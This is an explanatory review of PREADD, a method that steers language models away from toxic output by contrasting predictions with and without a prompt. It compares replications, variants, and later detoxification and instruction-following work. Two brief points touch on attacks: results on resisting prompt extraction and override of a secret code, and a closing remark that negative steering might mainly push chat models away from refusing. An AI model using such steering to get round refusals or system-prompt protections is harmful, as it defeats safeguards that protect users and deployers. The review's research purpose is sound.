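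A better comparison would use the same sampling for every method, run each at several control strengths, and measure which achieves more control for the same loss of quality. Without that comparison, PREADD's advantage over FUDGE is well supported for very toxic openings but only suggested for sentiment.

### What the toxicity scores miss

Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Pei and colleagues used a similar definition in their prefix and gave it to the human raters, but theirs includes negative stereotypes even when they are politely worded.

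The service also makes errors that matter for steering. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. They found that it misses hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognize, and too often flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and writing about LGBTQIA+ people. A steering method could therefore lower its score by replacing open insults with veiled ones, or by avoiding certain dialects and any mention of certain groups. Pei and colleagues acknowledge the bias against African-American English and the risk of optimizing too hard for the score. They didn't test whether PREADD has either side effect, though the human ratings make it unlikely that the whole improvement is an artefact of the scoring.

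Hartmann and colleagues point out that the toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence under an artificial assumption that half of all texts are toxic. It doesn't measure an amount of harm, so a fall from 0.375 to 0.299 shows that the text became less toxic by Perspective's measure, not that it contained 20% less toxicity.

Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because Google retrained the model without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They found 11,676 openings above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, down from 21,744 when the dataset was released in 2020. It therefore isn't safe to compare the PREADD paper's 0.299 with a figure from another paper, though comparisons within the paper should be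 safe as long as its authors scored all the methods at about the same time.

### Repeating the tests now

The two base models are open, and Pei and colleagues published their code. Anyone with a suitable GPU can still generate the texts, but scoring them in the same way is difficult.

Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, stopped taking requests for access in February and will close the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Only existing users can still score new text, and only for a few more weeks. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but that archive doesn't cover the new text a steering method produces.

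The perplexity scores can no longer be reproduced exactly, because Pei and colleagues computed them with davinci, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which went offline in January 2024. OpenAI had announced its retirement in *GPT-4 API general availability* in July 2023, the month the PREADD paper came out. The suggested replacement for davinci, davinci-002, was due to shut down on September 28, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. By November it was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, so it has presumably gone too.

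The perplexity scorer is easy to replace, since any open language model can compute perplexity, provided the same one scores every method. For toxicity, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it shares Perspective's standard for what counts as toxic. Whichever scorer is used, the base model and FUDGE need to be run and scored again along with PREADD, because the 2023 figures can't serve as a baseline for the new scores.

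## How other groups tested and changed the method

Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich published an independent test of PREADD in November 2023. They used PREADD as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to overstate its performance.

They randomly selected 2,000 toxic messages from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan and had each method write a reply of up to 32 tokens. PREADD used almost the same prefix as in the original toxicity test, except that it described a conversation. Perspective scored the replies for toxicity, and the unmodified model scored them for perplexity. The comparison included FUDGE and self-debiasing, an older method that also uses a toxic prompt.

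| Method | Llama-2-13b: toxicity | Perplexity | Pythia-12b: toxicity | Perplexity | MPT-7b: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | .288 | 13.5 | .264 | 22.9 | .269 | 19.8 |
| Self-debiasing | .251 | 15.5 | .230 | 27.7 | .253 | 22.5 |
| FUDGE | .234 | 14.7 | .212 | 24.4 | .241 | 20.6 |
| PREADD | .208 | 12.7 | .183 | 32.4 | .190 | 23.1 |

At strength α = −1.5, PREADD reduced toxicity by 28% to 31% on the three models, while FUDGE reduced it by 10% to 20%. In the original comparison, only FUDGE discarded improbable tokens. That difference in sampling probably doesn't explain the result here, because FUDGE's perplexity is slightly above the unmodified model's rather than far below it. The comparison is still uncertain because FUDGE was again run at only one strength.

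PREADD's effect on fluency varied widely between models. It raised perplexity by 41% on Pythia-12b and 17% on MPT-7b, but lowered it slightly on Llama-2-13b. A value of α that does little harm to fluency in one model may therefore be too strong for another.

On the much smaller GPT-2 models, Dekoninck and colleagues weakened PREADD to α = −1. FUDGE did slightly better on the two smallest (117 million and 345 million parameters), scoring 0.27 on both against PREADD's 0.28 and 0.29. PREADD was ahead by 0.01 on the two larger ones. The researchers' explanation is that small models can't interpret the toxic prompt as well. That makes sense, since PREADD depends entirely on how the model responds to one sentence, while FUDGE uses a separate classifier. The differences are too small to rank the methods, but PREADD doesn't have the clear advantage on GPT-2 that it had on the larger models.

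They also repeated the film review test, but this time PREADD started from a prompt describing the desired sentiment and subtracted the effect of a prompt describing the opposite one. It beat FUDGE on all three larger models in both directions. On Llama-2-13b, for example, it scored .398 against FUDGE's .328 when turning negative reviews positive. This supports the original ranking on sentiment, but the set-up differs too much to confirm the size of the lead.

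### Changing only the tokens that the toxic prompt favours

With a negative α, PREADD lowers the probability of tokens that the toxic prefix makes more likely and raises the probability of tokens that it makes less likely, which can make a nonsense token likely. One-sided control makes only the first change.

Dekoninck and colleagues do this with their union operator. For each token, it takes the higher of the probabilities with and without the toxic prompt. They multiply the logarithm of that value by a weight λ, subtract the result from the log-probability without the toxic prompt, and divide the difference by 1 − λ so that the weights add up to one.

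If the plain probability is the higher one, this gives

(log P(plain) − λ log P(plain)) / (1 − λ) = log P(plain)

and the token keeps its original score. If the toxic prompt makes the token more likely, the result is

(log P(plain) − λ log P(toxic)) / (1 − λ) = log P(plain) − λ/(1 − λ) × d

where d is the shift in log-probability that the prompt causes, as before. The control strength is therefore α = −λ/(1 − λ), the same conversion as for PREADD. For the union operator they used λ = 0.96, which looks only moderately larger than PREADD's 0.6 but gives α = −24.

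PREADD would produce gibberish at that strength. In the earlier four-token example, one-sided control at −24 practically eliminates the insult but raises the nonsense token's probability only from one in 1,000 to one in 800, because the insult's probability is spread across the other tokens. However, it nearly bans every token that the toxic prompt makes clearly more likely. If the toxic prompt makes a harmless word just 10% more likely, the word's score falls by a factor of about ten.

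| Method | Llama-2-13b: toxicity | Perplexity | Pythia-12b: toxicity | Perplexity | MPT-7b: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREADD, α = −1.5 | .208 | 12.7 | .183 | 32.4 | .190 | 23.1 |
| Union, α = −24 | .201 | 11.1 | .170 | 22.9 | .193 | 19.7 |
| Union, α = −24, with classifier | .172 | 11.4 | .148 | 23.9 | .174 | 20.3 |

The union operator's main benefit is fluency. Its toxicity scores are close to PREADD's, and very slightly worse on MPT-7b, but perplexity on Pythia-12b and MPT-7b returns to the unmodified model's level. It seems that PREADD lost fluency on those two models mostly by boosting tokens, which does little to reduce toxicity. Even with one-sided control, perplexity rose to 26.2 on Pythia-12b and 24.2 on MPT-7b at λ = 0.99 (α = −99).

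Adding FUDGE's classifier reduced toxicity further. The best version, with λ = 0.99, reached .162 on Llama-2-13b. Dekoninck and colleagues write the classifier's weight as 0.04 or 0.01, but dividing by 1 − λ gives 1 in both cases, the strength at which FUDGE normally runs. The gain therefore comes from using both methods in full and requires a trained classifier.

They also asked GPT-4 to choose the less toxic and more relevant of two replies. It preferred the union operator without a classifier to PREADD by 40% to 38% on Llama-2-13b, 41% to 33% on Pythia-12b and 41% to 32% on MPT-7b, and called the rest draws. The gap on Llama-2-13b could easily be chance. On sentiment, the union operator scored higher than PREADD in three of the six comparisons and lower in three. The union operator looks like a safer version of PREADD, but not a much more effective one.

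### Self-debiasing, the earlier one-sided method

One-sided control is older than PREADD. Timo Schick, Sahana Udupa and Hinrich Schütze used it in 2021 in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, for the reason that it changes the model's output as little as possible. Their method runs the model with and without a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat", and subtracts one probability from the other:

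Δ = P(token | text) − P(token | sentence, text)

If Δ is zero or positive, the token keeps its probability. If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the probability by exp(s × Δ), where s is the strength, and rescales all the probabilities. The method can handle several attributes at once by running the model with a sentence for each and using the most negative Δ.

The important difference is that self-debiasing uses a difference between probabilities, Δ, whereas PREADD uses a difference between log probabilities, d. Suppose a toxic prompt raises the probability of a common insult from 0.20 to 0.50. At s = 10, self-debiasing cuts the insult's weight to a twentieth. If the prompt instead raises the probability of a rare slur tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, Δ is only −0.0009 and the slur loses less than 1% of its weight. PREADD at α = −1.5 would divide that weight by about 32. Self-debiasing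 therefore does little about the many toxic words that are individually rare.

Schick, Udupa and Schütze tested their method on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1,225 openings that tend to draw toxic text from many models. They suppressed six attributes at once, including threats and profanity. The share of continuations that Perspective classed as toxic fell from 61% to 46% at s = 10 and to 30% at s = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at s = 100. Human raters judged continuations of 100 of the openings. They rated 20% toxic at s = 100, compared with 39% without the control, and found no loss of fluency.

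These results are much better than those from ETH Zurich, where self-debiasing came last on the three larger models and slightly raised toxicity on GPT-2 XL, from 0.31 to 0.33. Dekoninck and colleagues ran it only at s = 10, the weakest of the three settings in the 2021 paper, so their table probably understates its effect. How tokens are chosen may also matter, because the 2021 test used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so rarely picks the rare words that self-debiasing misses.

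### The same formula from image generation

Sanchez and colleagues published the same formula as PREADD, under the name classifier-free guidance, at the end of June 2023, about a week before the PREADD paper. They apparently reached it independently by adapting a technique from image generation.

Image generation went through a change similar to the step from FUDGE to PREADD. Researchers first steered image models towards a caption with a separate classifier, and later found that they could instead compare the image model's own predictions with and without the caption. Image models need special training to work without a caption, but language models can already continue a text with or without a prompt, so the method works on them without further training. The guidance strength γ is the same quantity as PREADD's α.

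Pei and colleagues mostly wanted to suppress an attribute, while Sanchez and colleagues mainly wanted models to follow their prompts more closely, so they used values of γ above 1. In one experiment, they gave the chatbot GPT4All an instruction such as to write a sad response, and amplified the difference between that and its default instruction. In 75% of comparisons at γ = 3, people preferred the amplified version to ordinary prompting for following the instruction, and relevance to the user's question didn't suffer. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because 75% was the highest result among six strengths, each with about 100 of the 611 votes.

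Amplifying a prompt helps on some tasks and hurts on others. At γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Since guidance doubles the computation, Sanchez and colleagues also compared it with running a model twice the size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two of the remaining four, and the larger model did better on the other two.

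Dekoninck and colleagues provide further evidence that users can adjust the strength of a prompt. They combined prompts for happiness, simplicity, formality and sports in a chat version of Llama 2, varied one weight at a time, and measured the output on 1,000 tasks. Most attributes increased steadily with their weights. Sports hardly increased at low weights, but at high weights it exceeded what a prompt alone achieved.

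### Contrasting prompts as a source of training data

PREADD has to run the model twice for every token it generates. *RLCD*, which Yang, Klein and colleagues published in July 2023, the same month as PREADD, moved the contrast between prompts into training instead.

RLCD takes ordinary chatbot requests from about 40,000 conversations and makes two versions of each. To train for harmlessness, for example, one version describes the answer as harmless and the other as harmful, in wording that is otherwise as similar as possible. The model answers both, and RLCD automatically labels the answer to the "harmless" version as better. A second model learns from these pairs to predict which answer is better, and its scores are the reward for fine-tuning the original model. The finished model needs only one run per token and no special prompt, but changing the attribute or its strength requires retraining.

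The usual alternative at the time was to generate two answers from the same prompt and ask a model which was better. Yang and colleagues argue that such answers are often too similar to judge. In their tests with LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD-trained model's answers on harmlessness in 85% of 1,000 comparisons. When LLaMA-30B produced the training pairs, the figure fell to 60%, and GPT-4 slightly preferred the alternative on helpfulness, 52% to 48%. Contrasting prompts seem most useful when the model is too weak to judge its own answers.

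The automatic labels aren't always right. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that nothing guarantees the answer to the positive prompt will be better, and adds a step in which the model scores both answers using a pair of contrasting prompts. Yang and colleagues' results support this argument, since the model that learned from LLaMA-7B's harmlessness pairs agreed with human judgements only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. But a scoring step can also make the results worse. When Yang and colleagues had LLaMA-7B relabel the pairs with ordinary scoring prompts, GPT-4 preferred the version without relabelling 86% of the time on harmlessness.

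Yang and colleagues suggest, but didn't try, using PREADD to adjust how much the answers from the two prompts differ. This could produce pairs that are harder to tell apart but still correctly labelled.

### Instruction-following models in 2025

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley applied the formula to system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. Models often fail to follow these instructions, especially when the user's request conflicts with them. Mu and colleagues amplified the system prompt's effect and added a plausibility threshold, which discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Pei and colleagues had recommended this kind of protection against improbable tokens.

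They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning the model to obey system prompts. The fine-tuning included DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of tests passed at a guidance strength of 1.5.

| Test | Original model | With guidance | Fine-tuned model | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on task despite distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
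| Following precise instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Resisting attempts to extract or override a secret code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Handwritten cases, about half with banned words | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Guidance clearly helped the original model on the first two tests. It made almost no difference on a fifth test, in which users tried to break set rules. Fine-tuning helped more than guidance on every test, and adding guidance after fine-tuning gained almost nothing. The threshold helped only modestly.

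These results show that the formula can still work on a model trained to follow instructions, at least for strengthening a prompt. They also suggest that it helps less as training improves. They provide little evidence about negative control, because the experiment did not test suppressing an attribute such as toxicity.

### Detoxification research in 2025 and 2026

Recent detoxification papers often still contrast two predictions, but get the toxic one from a trained model instead of a prompt. *UniDetox* fine-tunes GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generates text to which the original model assigns a much higher probability than the fine-tuned one does. Fine-tuning on that text makes other models less toxic, including OPT-6.7B, the main model in the PREADD paper. The baselines include safety prompts and DExperts without its expert model, but not PREADD.

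Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, intervene earlier, by rewriting toxic training text. They prompt a model to rewrite each passage without the toxicity, and use a small model fine-tuned on hate speech to identify which tokens to suppress. They found that ordinary contrastive decoding, which penalizes tokens the toxic model favours and masks improbable ones, often made the rewriting incoherent. Their solution, again one-sided, lowers only tokens that the toxic model prefers, and only those where the two models disagree most. At each step, the penalty is stronger when the models disagree more overall.

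After GPT-2 XL was trained on the rewritten text, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42% to 18%. The procedure also generates several rewrites and picks the best, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the one-sided control. Still, three groups have now arrived at some form of one-sided control, which is a good reason to try it before ordinary PREADD when the aim is to remove something, such as toxicity.

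TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), instead adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. It makes small random changes to them, generates a continuation after each, and uses a toxicity scorer to estimate which direction lowers the score. It repeats this a few times and stops once the score is below 0.5. On models including Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, TIDE usually gave the best balance of low toxicity and fluency among the methods the paper compared.

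Saglam and Kalogerias also list what 13 earlier methods require. Of these, only self-debiasing works without retraining, gradients or a trained helper model, and it needs just a handwritten prompt. PREADD isn't on the list, but with a static prefix it would have the same requirements as self-debiasing. TIDE doesn't need a handwritten prompt, but unlike PREADD, it needs a toxicity scorer while it runs and has to generate several whole continuations for each one it keeps.

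None of this work tests PREADD directly on a current model. An arXiv search for the method's name finds only the original paper, though a broader search might find tests that mention it less prominently. The newest model in the ETH Zurich comparison is Llama-2-13b, from 2023. Results on today's chat models could be quite different, because many are trained to refuse toxic requests. If a toxic prefix makes refusals more likely, rather than insults, a negative α would mainly steer the model away from refusing.
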